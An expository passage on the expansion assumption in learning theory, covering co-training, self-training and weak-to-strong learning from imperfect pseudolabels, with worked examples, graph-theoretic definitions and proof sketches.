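# The expansion condition, from co-training to weak-to-strong learning

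## Learning from imperfect labels and what expansion means

Expansion is an assumption about data that learning theorists use to explain how a model trained on faulty labels can be more accurate than the source of those labels. Roughly, it requires that any small group of inputs of one class has many close neighbours outside the group. The idea comes from graph theory and entered learning theory in 2004 with work on co-training, a method in which two classifiers label data for each other. Researchers later reworked it for self-training (a model learns from an earlier model's predictions), domain adaptation (the labels come from one kind of data and the model has to work on another) and weak-to-strong learning (a weak model labels data for a stronger one).

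All of these methods start from a situation where correct labels are expensive, so practitioners use cheap ones. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) uses a very coarse rule that labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". Such a rule is a *teacher*, and a language model that labels the same reviews could be one too. The teacher's labels are *pseudolabels*, the correct labels are the *ground truth*, and the model trained on the pseudolabels is the *student*. The teacher's *error rate*, written α, is the probability that the pseudolabel differs from the ground truth on a randomly drawn input. The student's *hypothesis class* is the set of classifiers that training can choose from, such as all linear classifiers over word counts.

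The phrase "weak-to-strong" comes from 2023 experiments reported in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., 2024), which finetuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model. With an extra confidence term in the training loss, the finetuned model performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks.

### The copying puzzle

Training selects the classifier that disagrees least with the pseudolabels. If the hypothesis class is flexible enough, it contains an exact copy of the teacher, which has zero disagreement with the pseudolabels and the same error rate as the teacher. Lang and colleagues point out that this can happen with the review rule. A student that sees only word counts can reproduce every pseudolabel, right or wrong, if its score rises sharply with each "incredible", falls sharply with each "horrible" and ignores the rest of the review. *Self-Training*,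 a survey by Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022), similarly reports that if a classifier labels all the unlabelled data at once, retraining on those labels produces a classifier that performs no better than the original.

But students often do outperform their teachers. Lang and colleagues used labels from the same two-word rule to train a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns a text into a vector. This student improved on the rule, most clearly on negative reviews. They call the effect *pseudolabel correction*.

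If the wrong labels were random flips, a student with enough data could average them away, because similar inputs would mostly carry the right label. Averaging does not explain how a student can outperform a teacher that is a fixed function of the input. Such a teacher gives the same wrong label to the same input every time, and its mistakes may all fall in one region of the data.

A little bookkeeping shows what an explanation has to deliver. Take two classes. Let D_bad be the probability that the student disagrees with the teacher on an input the teacher got wrong, and D_good the probability that it disagrees on an input the teacher got right. With only two labels, disagreeing with a wrong label means being right, so

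student's error = α − D_bad + D_good.

Training reduces the sum D_bad + D_good, regardless of how the sum divides between the two terms. Suppose α is 10% and the student disagrees with the teacher on 7% of inputs. If 6 of those 7 percentage points fall on the teacher's mistakes and 1 on its correct labels, the student's error is 5%. If 1 falls on the mistakes and 6 on the correct labels, the error is 15%, with the same training score. With more than two classes, these figures are lower bounds on the error, because the student can reject a wrong label and still choose another wrong one. A theory of pseudolabel correction must therefore explain why the student's disagreements should fall mostly on the teacher's mistakes.

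### Neighbourhoods, and what it costs to repeat a mistake

Expansion proofs use a geometric argument. Each input x has a *neighbourhood* N(x), the set of inputs that count as close to x. For text, this might be the fluent paraphrases of x. For images, it might be everything within a small distance of x, or everything that data augmentation (such as cropping or recolouring) can connect to x. Closeness is symmetric, so if x' is a neighbour of x, then x is a neighbour of x'. The neighbourhood of a set V, written N(V), is the union of the neighbourhoods of its members.

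Wei, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, give the informal version of the condition that most readers will meet first. Within a class, every small set V should satisfy

P(N(V)) ≥ c · P(V), with c greater than 1,

where P is the probability of drawing an input from that set, given the class. The number c is the expansion factor. "Small" has to be there because probabilities stop at 1, and a set holding 60% of a class cannot have a neighbourhood twice its size.

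In a small example, six reviews are all truly positive and equally likely. The teacher mislabels two of them, a and b, and labels the other four, p, q, r and s, correctly. Review a's neighbours are p and q, review b's are r and s, and there are no other connections. Every review also counts as its own neighbour, so {a} has a neighbourhood of three reviews and {a, b} has a neighbourhood of six, and the neighbourhood of each set of mistakes is three times as large as the set itself.

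Suppose the student is *consistent*, meaning that it gives neighbours the same label. Then a, p and q must share a label, and so must b, r and s. If the student repeats the teacher's mistake on a, it must also label p and q negative, which contradicts their correct pseudolabels. Repeating the mistake therefore avoids one disagreement with the pseudolabels but creates two others.

| Student | Disagreements with the pseudolabels | Mistakes against the ground truth |
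|---|---|---|
| Consistent, both groups positive | 2 | 0 |
| Consistent, one group positive and one negative | 3 | 3 |
| Consistent, both groups negative | 4 | 6 |
| Inconsistent exact copy of the teacher | 0 | 2 |

Among consistent students, the one that fits the pseudolabels best makes no mistakes, even though it never had access to a true label. It still cannot fit the pseudolabels perfectly, as the calculation above shows.

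The argument fails if a few connections are moved. Suppose a and b are neighbours only of each other. The set {a, b} is then its own neighbourhood, so it does not expand, and a student can copy both mistakes while staying perfectly consistent. Consistency without expansion therefore corrects nothing here. If a instead has just one correctly labelled neighbour, repeating the mistake and correcting it each produce one disagreement, so training favours neither. For training to favour the correction, the correct neighbours have to outweigh the mistakes. Wei and colleagues put this in terms of c. The correctly labelled neighbours of the mistaken region have at least c − 1 times the probability of the region itself, so the tie in the drawing corresponds to c = 2.

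Unlike real data, the drawing has no mislabelled review with a mislabelled neighbour. In general, some neighbours of a repeated mistake also have wrong pseudolabels, and a student that repeats those too is not penalized for them. To allow for these neighbours, Wei and colleagues' theorem on learning from a teacher's labels requires c above 3. The argument applied expansion only to sets of mislabelled inputs. Later versions differ on whether the theorem requires expansion of all small sets or only of those on which some student could err.

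### What graph theory supplies

The data form a graph in which each input is a vertex and an edge joins every two neighbours. Graph theorists have studied expansion in graphs since the 1970s. *Expanders* (2018) informally describes an expander as a graph in which every set of vertices has a comparable number of neighbours outside the set. This description can be made exact in several ways, and the learning papers use more than one of them. Except where noted, the definitions below come from Hoory, Linial and Wigderson's survey, *Expander Graphs and Their Applications* (2006).

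The *vertex expansion* of a graph is the lowest value, over all sets S up to some permitted size, of the number of vertices outside S that have a neighbour in S, divided by the size of S. A variant counts all the neighbours of S, including those inside it. The learning condition above is close to that variant, with probabilities in place of counts. An input in the learning condition is normally its own neighbour, so c = 1 means no growth, whereas no growth is 0 when only outside neighbours are counted.

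*Edge expansion* counts edges instead. It is the smallest ratio of edges leaving S to vertices in S, over all sets S containing at most half the vertices. *Conductance* is a weighted version of edge expansion. Each edge has a weight, and the conductance of a set is the share of its total edge weight that leads out of it, or equivalently the chance that a random step started inside the set ends outside. A set that has many neighbours but reaches most of them only through very light edges has high vertex expansion but low conductance. In text, such neighbours could be possible paraphrases that almost never occur, and the later notion of robust expansion deals with this case.

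The proofs require a numerical amount of expansion, not just that each class be connected, because actual students are consistent on most inputs but not all. A student that was consistent everywhere would give each connected class a single label, so connectedness would be enough. When a student is inconsistent on a few inputs, the shape of the graph determines how many inputs it can mislabel. In a class of 1,024 inputs arranged in a ring, each with two neighbours, a student can mislabel 386 consecutive inputs and be inconsistent on only four, two at each end of the stretch. The same 1,024 inputs can instead be arranged as a ten-dimensional cube, where each input is a string of ten bits and its neighbours are the strings that differ from it in one bit. By the exact formula in Hoory and colleagues' survey, any set of 386 vertices in this cube has at least 252 outside neighbours. A student that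 mislabels 386 inputs is therefore inconsistent on at least 252 others, about a quarter of the class. Both graphs are connected, but only in the cube does a low rate of inconsistency rule out a large mislabelled region.

The cube also shows why the condition is usually limited to small sets. A set of k vertices has at least k(10 − log₂ k) edges leaving it, with equality when the set is a smaller cube. The minimum per vertex is 10 edges for a single vertex, 5 for a set of 32, and 1 for half the cube. Small sets tend to expand better, so a theorem makes a weaker assumption if it needs expansion only for sets up to the size of the teacher's mistakes, rather than up to half of each class.

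The *Cheeger constant* is the older, continuous version of edge expansion. For a curved space, one cuts the space in two, divides the area of the cut by the volume of the smaller part, and takes the lowest value over all cuts. A dumb-bell has a small Cheeger constant because a cut through the handle has a tiny area compared with the volume of either weight. For a probability distribution, probability takes the place of volume. If the neighbourhood of a set consists of all points within distance r of it, then the factor c is at least exp(ηr), where η is the Cheeger constant, as Wei and colleagues note from earlier work on sampling. The bound is exponential because the growth compounds. Each thin layer added around the set brings in probability at a rate of at least η times what the set already holds, as long as the set stays below half of the total. With η = 5 and r = 0.1, for example, c is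 at least about 1.65.

The graph has a vertex for every input that could occur, and the training set is a sparse sample of these inputs. Two training images are almost never neighbours at the small radii these proofs use, so a graph drawn on the training set alone would have hardly any edges. Wei and colleagues therefore assume expansion for the population and rely on the student's consistency on the sample to generalize to unseen inputs. A neural network can plausibly generalize this way, but a nearest-neighbour method would have to find the connections in the sample itself, which takes an amount of data that grows exponentially with the dimension.

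### Consistency and separation

Expansion is a property of the data and the chosen neighbourhoods, and it helps only if the student is consistent on those neighbourhoods. The word-count student for film reviews is not, since its score drops from strongly positive to zero when "an incredible film" is paraphrased as "a marvellous film". A classifier built on SentenceBERT vectors is more likely to treat the two alike, which fits with it being the one that improved on the rule. Proofs handle consistency in two broad ways. Wei and colleagues put it into the training objective, as a penalty on the share of inputs for which some transformed version receives a different label. Lang and colleagues leave the objective unchanged and include inconsistency as a term in the error bound, since most students in practice are trained without such a penalty. The strictness of the consistency condition also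 varies between papers, from agreement with every neighbour to agreement with most.

The other requirement is *separation*, meaning that few inputs may have close neighbours of another class. If a positive and a negative review are neighbours, a consistent student must get one of them wrong, and the ground truth is itself inconsistent. Wei and colleagues assume separation explicitly. They use a number μ to bound the share of inputs whose transformed versions can cross into another class, and μ also appears in their error bound. The theorems of Lang and colleagues have no separate assumption, but separation still matters because a student that is right on both sides of a cross-class pair is inconsistent at that pair, which increases the bound. Co-training secures separation by assuming that each of the two parts of an input is enough to determine the label.

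Semi-supervised learning, which combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones, relied on an assumption like separation long before expansion was introduced. Amini and colleagues call this assumption smoothness. It holds that two examples in the same dense region should share a label, and that class boundaries should run through sparse regions. Expansion adds a measure of how strongly each part of a class connects to the rest of it. It is also a weaker requirement than tight clustering, because two inputs of the same class may lie much farther apart than two inputs of different classes, provided that chains of neighbours link the same-class pair and not the other pair.

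The choice of neighbourhood involves a trade-off between expansion and separation. A wider radius or a more aggressive augmentation gives every set more neighbours and so raises c, but it also makes separation harder to satisfy. If each input may move by a distance r, two inputs are neighbours whenever they lie within 2r of each other, so the classes must be more than 2r apart. Similarly, cropping images may usefully connect two photographs of dogs, but crops that leave only grass also connect dogs with sheep.

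## Co-training: from independent views to expanding views

Co-training gets around a teacher's systematic mistakes by giving teacher and student different parts of each input. Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, introduced the method by classifying university web pages. Each page has two kinds of text, the words on the page and the words in links to it from other pages. A page is probably a faculty member's home page if a link to it reads "my advisor", and the phrase "research interests" on the page is another sign of this.

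Each kind of text is a *view*. An input is a pair x = (x₁, x₂), here page text and link text, and Blum and Mitchell assume that either view alone determines the label. Suppose a few hand-labelled pages train a crude link classifier that recognises "my advisor". It can pick out unlabelled pages that such links point to, and the page-text classifier can train on these as positive examples, even when their wording is unlike anything in the labelled set. The page-text classifier then labels pages for the link classifier in the same way.

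Blum and Mitchell tested co-training on 1,051 pages from four computer science departments, to find course home pages (22% of the total). Each run started from 3 positive and 9 negative labelled pages. In each of 30 rounds, each classifier labelled the one positive and three negative pages it was most confident about from a small pool, and both classifiers then retrained on the enlarged set. The page-text classifier's test error fell from 12.9% when trained on the 12 labelled pages alone to 6.2% after co-training, and the combined classifier's fell from 11.1% to 5.0%. The link classifier barely improved (12.4% to 11.6%), perhaps because links contain so few words. These are averages over five random splits of a single dataset, so they don't establish how often the method works.

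The same paper draws the data as a graph with a vertex for every possible page text on the left and one for every possible link text on the right. Every page that can occur is an edge joining its two views, whereas inputs were vertices in the graphs of the previous section. Since each view determines the label, edges that share a vertex must share a label, and so must all edges in a connected component. A learner that only memorises could therefore label a whole component from one labelled page. If the data formed two components of equal probability, m random labelled pages would leave the label of a new page undetermined with probability (1/2)^m. If the two views are always identical, every edge is its own component and unlabelled data do not help.

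Blum and Mitchell also asked how many unlabelled pages a learner needs to identify the components. The answer depends on the minimum cut, the smallest total probability of edges whose removal would split a component. With N vertices in each column, a number of pages on the order of (log N)/(minimum cut) is enough. Their 1998 analysis therefore already measured how strongly the data are connected, but it used the weight of the weakest cut, whereas expansion measures a cut's weight relative to the size of the piece cut off.

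### Independence turns mistakes into random noise

Memorising doesn't work when almost every page text is new. For this case, Blum and Mitchell assume that the views are *independent given the label*. Once we know that a page is a course page, its link text gives no further information about its page text. They consider this a somewhat plausible starting point because the person who links to a page usually didn't write it.

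Under this assumption, the mistakes of a link-based teacher look random to a student that uses only page text. The teacher's errors depend only on the link text, which is unrelated to the page text among course pages, so the teacher errs at the same rate on course pages whatever their wording. The student's labels are flipped at one constant rate, a, on positive pages and another, b, on negative pages, which is the situation in which averaging works.

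Blum and Mitchell prove that a student can learn to any accuracy from even a very poor teacher, as long as a + b is less than 1 and the student's hypothesis class is learnable under ordinary random label noise. Blum (2018), in *Semi-Supervised Learning*, gives the example of the word "syllabus" appearing on a third of course pages and a sixth of other pages. A teacher that labels a page positive when it contains the word has a = 2/3 and b = 1/6. It mislabels most course pages, but a + b is 5/6, so its labels are usable.

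The general calculation is short. Let p be the share of pages that are truly positive, r the share that the teacher labels positive, and q the share of those that really are positive. Then a = 1 − qr/p and b = (1 − q)r/(1 − p), and adding them gives

a + b = 1 − r(q − p) / (p(1 − p)).

This is below 1 whenever the teacher labels some pages positive (r > 0) and pages with a positive pseudolabel are more likely to be positive than pages overall (q > p). The theorem requires both r and q − p to exceed a small fixed amount, and Blum and Mitchell call such a teacher weakly useful.

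Training the student to minimise disagreement with the pseudolabels can select a useless classifier. With the "syllabus" teacher, a student that labels every page negative disagrees with the pseudolabels on a third of course pages, while the ground truth disagrees on two thirds. On other pages, the two disagree with the pseudolabels equally often. Blum and Mitchell instead compute the disagreement rate separately for pages with positive pseudolabels and pages with negative ones, and minimise the sum. If half of all pages are course pages, the all-negative classifier scores 1 on this measure and the ground truth scores 7/9. In general, the measure is a linear function of the same sum computed with true labels, so a student that lowers one also lowers the other.

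This is a proof of pseudolabel correction, and Lang and colleagues later recovered a bound of this kind from an expansion theorem. The result still holds under some violations of the assumption that each view determines the label. The extended version of the 1998 paper allows the correct classifiers for the two views to disagree on some pages, as long as independence holds and the classifiers remain positively correlated.

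The weak point is the assumption that the views are independent given the label. It implies that every positive page text can occur with every positive link text, so all positive pages form one component of the graph and all negative pages form another. Only four labellings fit such a graph: the correct one, its reverse, all positive and all negative. A teacher slightly better than chance is enough to choose among them. In the conference version, Blum and Mitchell comment that their theorem shows why the assumption "is not really so plausible after all". *A Discriminative Model for Semi-Supervised Learning* (Balcan and Blum, 2010) shows that the assumption is strong enough for an efficient algorithm to co-train linear classifiers to any desired accuracy from a single labelled example.

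### Why a single round was enough

The 1998 theorem uses the weak teacher once, to label the data, and the student in the other view then averages out the noise. But Blum and Mitchell ran their algorithm on web pages for 30 rounds. Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester (2001) note in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training* that the theorem and the iterative algorithm have no apparent relationship.

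Their own result keeps the independence assumption but starts from something that can be measured without labels, namely how often two classifiers agree. Each classifier works in its own view and may abstain. Take a label i, and look at the inputs that the second classifier labels i and on which the first does not abstain. Let d be the share of these on which the first classifier gives some other label. With unlimited unlabelled data, the bound is

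error of the first classifier on class i ≤ d / (1 − 2d),

where the error counts only inputs on which it does not abstain, and d must be below one half for every label. If the classifiers disagree on 5% of these inputs, for example, the error is at most about 5.6%. With finite data, a sampling term is added to the numerator and twice that term is subtracted from the denominator. The term shrinks as the sample grows and rises with the length of the rules' descriptions.

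The proof uses the fact that two classifiers that are independent given the label can agree often only if both track the label. A lemma shows that at least a fraction 1 − 2d of the inputs that the second classifier labels i belong to class i. On those inputs, the first classifier errs at its usual rate for the class, because the two classifiers are independent given the label. So d is at least (1 − 2d) times the error, which rearranges to the bound. This holds only up to a renaming of the classes, since unlabelled data cannot show which group is which, and a few labelled examples are needed to settle that. The bound covers every pair of classifiers at once, however the learner found them.

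*Bootstrapping* (Abney, 2002) relaxed independence to *weak dependence*. To compare this condition with the alternatives, consider only positive pages. Let S₁ be the set of page texts that the current page classifier confidently labels positive, and let Pr(S₁) be the share of positive pages whose text is in S₁. Suppose S₁ is tiny, and a link learner trains on the pages whose text is in S₁ until it misses at most a share τ of them. Let S₂ be the set of link texts that the learner now labels positive.

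Under independence, S₂ covers the same share of the whole positive class as of the training pages, so Pr(S₂) is at least 1 − τ. In *Co-Training and Expansion* (Balcan, Blum and Yang, 2004), weak dependence requires only that Pr(A₂ | S₁) ≥ λ · Pr(A₂) for some constant λ > 0 and every set of link texts A₂. The set of link texts that the learner missed has probability at most τ given S₁, so under weak dependence it has probability at most τ/λ in the positive class. S₂ therefore still covers nearly all of the positive class if τ is small enough.

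The last row of the table shows a form of expansion from the same paper, defined in the next part. The figures are for the case where S₁ covers 1% of the positive class and τ = 0.02, λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.2.

| Assumption about the views | Guaranteed size of S₂ after one round | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Independence given the label | 1 − τ | 98% |
| Weak dependence | 1 − τ/λ | 96% |
| Right expansion | (1 + ε) · Pr(S₁) | 1.2% |

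Under both older assumptions, the learner can go from recognizing 1% of the class to recognizing nearly all of it in one step. If real data satisfied either assumption, co-training wouldn't need many rounds.

### Expansion in place of independence

Balcan and colleagues look for an assumption under which iteration is worthwhile. They fix the initial confident sets and follow how these grow. A hypothesis in each view either labels an input positive with confidence or abstains, so the two hypotheses are simply sets, S₁ of page texts and S₂ of link texts. For any such pair, the positive examples fall into three groups according to whether both views are confident, exactly one is, or neither is. The positive class is *ε-expanding* if, for every S₁ and S₂ made up of positive views,

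Pr(exactly one confident) ≥ ε · min[Pr(both confident), Pr(neither confident)].

Co-training makes progress on the examples on the left, because one classifier can supply a label that the other lacks. If there are no such examples, co-training stalls. The minimum on the right serves the same purpose as the word "small" in the informal version of expansion.

In the two-column graph, S₁ and S₂ together form a set of vertices. Examples with exactly one confident view are the edges that leave this set, and examples with two are the edges inside it. The condition is therefore about edges, and Balcan and colleagues present it as an analogue of edge expansion and conductance. It converts exactly to a bound on conductance. An edge inside the set counts at both of its ends, so the share of the set's edge weight that leads out is Pr(exactly one) divided by Pr(exactly one) + 2 · Pr(both). A positive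 class is ε-expanding if and only if this share is at least ε/(2 + ε) for every set holding up to half of the total edge weight. For ε = 0.2, that threshold is about 9%. The condition of Wei and colleagues is closer to vertex expansion.

#### Left-right expansion

The same paper offers a second definition that is closer to what happens in a round of training. The positive class is *ε-right-expanding* if, whenever Pr(S₁) ≤ 1/2 and Pr(S₂ | S₁) ≥ 1 − ε,

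Pr(S₂) ≥ (1 + ε) · Pr(S₁).

In other words, a set of link texts that covers almost everything S₁ covers must be noticeably larger than S₁. Left expansion is the same condition with the views exchanged, and left-right expansion requires both conditions. Left-right expansion implies the main definition with a slightly smaller constant, ε′ = ε/(1 + ε), so ε = 0.25 gives ε′ = 0.2. The main definition does not always imply left-right expansion.

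The proof shows that if the main definition fails, so does left-right expansion. If it fails, some pair of sets S₁ and S₂ has X < ε′ · min(B, N), where B, X and N are the probabilities that both, exactly one and neither of an example's views fall in their sets. We can assume that B ≤ N, because replacing both sets with their complements swaps B and N. We can also assume that Pr(S₁) ≤ Pr(S₂), because the views are interchangeable.

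1. The smaller set has Pr(S₁) ≤ B + X/2, which is at most 1/2 because B ≤ N and the three probabilities sum to 1.
2. S₂ covers nearly all of S₁, since Pr(S₂ | S₁) = B/Pr(S₁) ≥ B/(B + X) > 1/(1 + ε′) ≥ 1 − ε.
3. But S₂ is hardly larger than S₁, since Pr(S₂) ≤ B + X < (1 + ε′)B ≤ (1 + ε) · Pr(S₁).

The first two lines are the premises of right expansion, and the third contradicts its conclusion.

#### Expansion relative to a hypothesis class

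Requiring every pair of sets to expand is often too strong. If each page text occurs with exactly one link text and vice versa, then for any set of pages and the matching set of links, there is no example on which only one view is confident, so the pair does not expand. Balcan and colleagues also define expansion with respect to a pair of hypothesis classes, which requires the inequality only for sets the two learners could output. A learner that cannot accept one page text without accepting many similar ones will never output most of the sets that fail. This version assumes less about the data because the learners' generalization provides some of the connections between examples.

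In their cluster example, the inputs in each view fall into clusters of equal probability, each cluster is wholly positive or wholly negative, and the learners can only accept or reject whole clusters. Each cluster in the first view goes together with just three clusters in the second. Independence fails, because it would require a positive cluster to go with every positive cluster in the other view equally often. Weak dependence also fails, because a cluster has zero probability of going with any cluster other than its three. But the data still expand with respect to these learners if the graph of associations between clusters is an expander, and a random graph with three connections per vertex is an expander with high probability. The label of one example then spreads to its whole cluster, then to three clusters in the other view, then to the clusters associated with those, and so on.

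In the other example, which is geometric, the positive class in each view is an axis-parallel box in d dimensions. The first view x₁ is a uniformly random point of the positive box, and x₂ is a copy of x₁ with one randomly chosen coordinate resampled. If d is at least 2 and S₁ and S₂ are smaller boxes that do not overlap along any axis, x₁ can never fall in S₁ while x₂ falls in S₂, so the views are too strongly dependent to satisfy weak dependence. Yet Balcan and colleagues report that the distribution expands with ε of order 1/d.

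A simple pair of sets shows why we can't expect more expansion than this. Let both S₁ and S₂ be the half of the box in which the first coordinate is below its midpoint. The two views fall on different sides only if that coordinate is the one redrawn (probability 1/d) and it crosses the midpoint (probability 1/2). Exactly one view is therefore confident with probability 1/(2d), and the ratio in the definition is 2/(2d − 1), or about 0.105 in ten dimensions.

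### Growth from round to round

Each round starts with confident sets S₁ and S₂. The algorithm collects unlabelled examples on which at least one view is confident and passes them to the learners in both views as positive examples. The learners return new confident sets T₁ and T₂. Balcan and colleagues first show that the part of the positive class on which both views are confident grows by a constant factor.

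**Growth lemma.** Suppose that Pr(both S₁ and S₂) ≤ Pr(neither), and that T₁ and T₂ each miss at most a fraction ε/8 of the examples covered by S₁ or S₂. Then Pr(both T₁ and T₂) ≥ (1 + ε/2) · Pr(both S₁ and S₂).

To prove it, write B for Pr(both S₁ and S₂) and take ε to be at most 1. By expansion, exactly one view is confident with probability at least εB, so at least one is confident with probability at least (1 + ε)B. The learners train on these examples. Each misses at most a share ε/8 of them, so together they miss at most ε/4, and both accept the rest. Hence

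Pr(both T₁ and T₂) ≥ (1 − ε/4)(1 + ε)B = (1 + 3ε/4 − ε²/4)B ≥ (1 + ε/2)B.

The last step uses ε² ≤ ε. Expansion provides a gain of ε, and the learners' inaccuracy may cancel up to half of it.

With ε = 0.2, the guaranteed growth is a factor of 1.1 per round. If both views start confident on 1% of the positive class, reaching half of it at this rate takes about 41 rounds, since 1.1⁴¹ is roughly 50. If the views were independent, one round would be enough from the same starting point.

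A second lemma covers the later stage, when the share of the class on which both views are confident exceeds the share on which neither is. Let u be the share on which the two views are not both confident. Expansion now implies that the share on which exactly one view is confident is at least ε times the share on which neither is, so the latter is at most u/(1 + ε). Learners that are accurate enough keep most of this reduction. By the intermediate steps of the lemma, when ε = 0.2, each round multiplies u by at most about 0.883, so 19 more rounds are enough to reduce it from one half to 5%.

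The main theorem puts the stages together. It assumes that the positive class is ε-expanding with respect to the two hypothesis classes, that these classes contain correct classifiers, and that at the start at least one view is confident with probability at least ρ_init. Then co-training reaches error ε_fin with probability at least 1 − δ_fin after

N = O( (1/ε) · log(1/ε_fin) + (1/ε) · (1/ρ_init) )

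rounds. In every round the learners must run with error at most ε · ε_fin/8 and failure probability at most δ_fin/(2N). The final classifier labels an input positive if either view is confident. The accuracy requirement is severe: for ε = 0.2 and a final error of 5%, each learner may miss only 0.125% of the examples it trains on.

The dependence on ρ_init looks worse than necessary. The confident part grows geometrically, so the first stage should take a number of rounds proportional to log(1/ρ_init). For a starting share of 1%, this logarithm is 4.6, whereas 1/ρ_init is 100. The proof derives geometric growth but then states the looser figure, 1/ρ_init. The theorem is still correct because log(1/ρ_init) is smaller than 1/ρ_init.

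The proof also uses a conservative growth factor. "Both" can overtake "neither" before it reaches one half, and from that point the growth lemma no longer applies. Balcan and colleagues therefore use the factor 1 + ε/16 for the entire first stage, which would raise the 41 rounds to about 315. This choice seems to matter little, because if "both" has overtaken "neither" while still below one half, at least one view is already confident on more than half of the class.

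### Learners that are never confident and wrong

The theorem assumes less about the data but more about the learners. Blum and Mitchell needed a student that tolerates random noise, whereas Balcan and colleagues need learners that train only on positive examples and never accept a negative input. For boxes, a learner can do this by returning the smallest box that encloses the positive examples it has seen, which always lies inside the true box. Conjunctions of simple conditions are learnable in the same way. No such guarantee is available for many richer classes, including the neural networks in later papers. In return for the stronger assumption, only the positive class has to expand, which suits a task where the positives are documents on one topic and the negatives are everything else.

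In the first expansion theorem, every pseudolabel is correct. The classifier acting as teacher labels some inputs and leaves the rest unlabelled. The theorem explains how the student extends correct labels to those remaining inputs, but not how a student can overrule a teacher's mistakes, which was the puzzle in the previous section.

What happens when mistakes do get in is the subject of a heuristic analysis in the same paper. Suppose the two views disagree about the label on a share η of examples. Let cov be the share of positive examples on which some view is confident, and opp the share of negative examples that the classifiers have wrongly come to accept. If both regions expand at the same rate, it is natural to assume that in each round

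- cov increases by ε · cov · (1 − cov), plus η times the increase in opp, and
- opp increases by ε · opp · (1 − opp), plus η times the increase in cov,

with both capped at 1. At first cov grows exponentially while opp picks up only a small leakage from it. But once opp is above zero it grows exponentially as well, and it catches up when cov has no room left.

When half of all examples are positive, Balcan and colleagues find that accuracy rises until cov + opp = 1, then falls. They omit the calculation, but subtracting the second rule from the first shows that cov increases by more than opp exactly when (cov − opp)(1 − cov − opp) is positive. When cov is greater than opp, this means cov + opp must be less than 1. Accuracy therefore peaks when the confident region covers half of all the data, the same share as the true positive class. If the process continues past this point, the classifiers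 eventually accept every example, and accuracy falls to 50%.

They checked this on simulated clusters. Each view had 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative clusters, and every cluster in the first view was linked to three in the second. Each link went to a random cluster of the same class with probability 1 − η, and otherwise to one of the opposite class. Starting from a confident set of positive clusters, they let confidence spread along the links, with η set to 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. In all three runs, coverage of the positive class rose exponentially, and accuracy on the negative class collapsed in the same way a little later. Overall accuracy began to drop roughly where predicted. The synthetic graphs were built to match the assumptions, so the agreement is better evidence for the heuristic formulas than for behavior on real data.

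The simulation shows a limitation of expansion. Good connections spread wrong labels as efficiently as right ones, and the procedure never removes a wrong label once a classifier has accepted it. Wang and Zhou (2017), in *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms*, point to a similar problem in natural language processing experiments, where co-training stopped improving after some rounds and then got worse. They prove that each classifier and the amount of disagreement between the two stabilize as the rounds go on. In their own runs on the course pages, with a very small labelled set, disagreement rose for the first few rounds and then declined as the classifiers became more alike. By then, the classifiers can provide each other with little new information, and further rounds mostly risk overfitting to the mistakes already made.

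### How far expansion is necessary

Balcan and colleagues describe expansion as necessary "to some extent". If the current confident sets do not expand, there may be no example on which one view can help the other, and co-training stops. But they add in a footnote that their definition is stronger than the algorithm needs, because it requires every pair of sets to expand. Pairs that fail to expand do no harm if they are rare and unlikely to occur as confident sets.

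*A New Analysis of Co-Training* (Wang and Zhou, 2010) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for co-training to succeed in a simplified setting. It replaces the learner in each view with label propagation, a procedure that spreads labels along the edges of a similarity graph. Suppose that edges only join inputs of the same class, which is the counterpart of never being confident and wrong. Then co-training labels every unlabelled input correctly if and only if, in each round until everything has a label, there is some input that only one view has labelled. This holds exactly when every unlabelled input has a path to some labelled one in the graph that combines the edges of both views. If edges can also join different classes, then the influence of correctly labelled examples must also outweigh that of the others at every input that receives a label.

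Wang and Zhou point out that expansion is a stronger condition than theirs, because it sets a lower bound on the share of inputs that only one view has labelled, while their condition requires just one such input. For example, suppose the positive pages form two separate groups and no page connects them. The pair of sets consisting of one whole group does not expand, so the 2004 theorem does not apply. Co-training still succeeds if the initial labelled set includes a page from each group.

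Their condition, however, lacks the speed guarantee. Its proof bounds the number of rounds only by the number of connected components in the two graphs. If the clusters of the two views form a long chain, each linked to the next, co-training eventually reaches the end but may add only about one cluster per round. The two conditions are closely related for a finite graph, because any connected positive class is ε-expanding for some ε above zero, though that ε is tiny in a long chain. Connectedness determines whether correct labels can reach the whole class, and the size of ε determines how many rounds that takes and how accurate the learners must be along the way.

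The path condition is useful in practice because one can check it before training. Wang and Zhou used only the page text of the course dataset and randomly split its features into two artificial views ten times. They picked the split that connected the most unlabelled pages to labelled ones. The single-view graph had 27 connected components, compared with 13 for a random split and 9 for the selected split. Co-training on the selected split always had a lower error than the single view, and it had a lower error than a random split in all but a few settings, where the two were comparable.

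That experiment already does without two natural views. *Analyzing Co-training Style Algorithms* (Wang and Zhou, 2007) had shown that two learners can improve each other on a single view if they differ enough. Self-training theory later replaced natural views with neighbouring inputs, treating them as if they were two views of one example. The 2017 analysis quantifies how much two classifiers must differ. For its guarantee to cover the first round, their initial disagreement must exceed the error rate of either one plus half the error rate of the other. Two classifiers that each err on 10% of inputs would have to disagree on more than 15%. With two classes they can disagree on at most 20%, so each must share less than a quarter of its mistakes with the other.

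## Self-training without labels: neighbourhoods replace views

Most data do not come in two views. A photograph has nothing like the link text of a web page, and half a photograph may not be enough to tell what it shows. Wei and colleagues instead pair each input with a close neighbour, such as another photograph that looks almost the same. Treating an input and a randomly chosen neighbour as two views of one example gives the co-training setting again. These views are highly correlated, since one photograph reveals nearly everything about the other. That rules out independence and, in general, weak dependence. Expansion can still hold, because it only requires each group of inputs to have enough connections leading out of it.

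Wei and colleagues also study the classifier that minimises a single objective, rather than following confident sets through many rounds. Their first theorem uses no labels, not even a teacher's, so it shows what consistency and expansion can achieve on their own.

### Transformation sets and neighbourhoods

Fix a set of augmentations, such as crops and colour shifts, and a small radius r. The *transformation set* of an input x is

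B(x) = { x′ : ‖x′ − T(x)‖ ≤ r for some augmentation T }.

It contains every augmented version of x and everything within distance r of one. Without augmentation, it is just a ball of radius r around x. The neighbourhood is then

N(x) = { x′ : B(x) and B(x′) overlap }.
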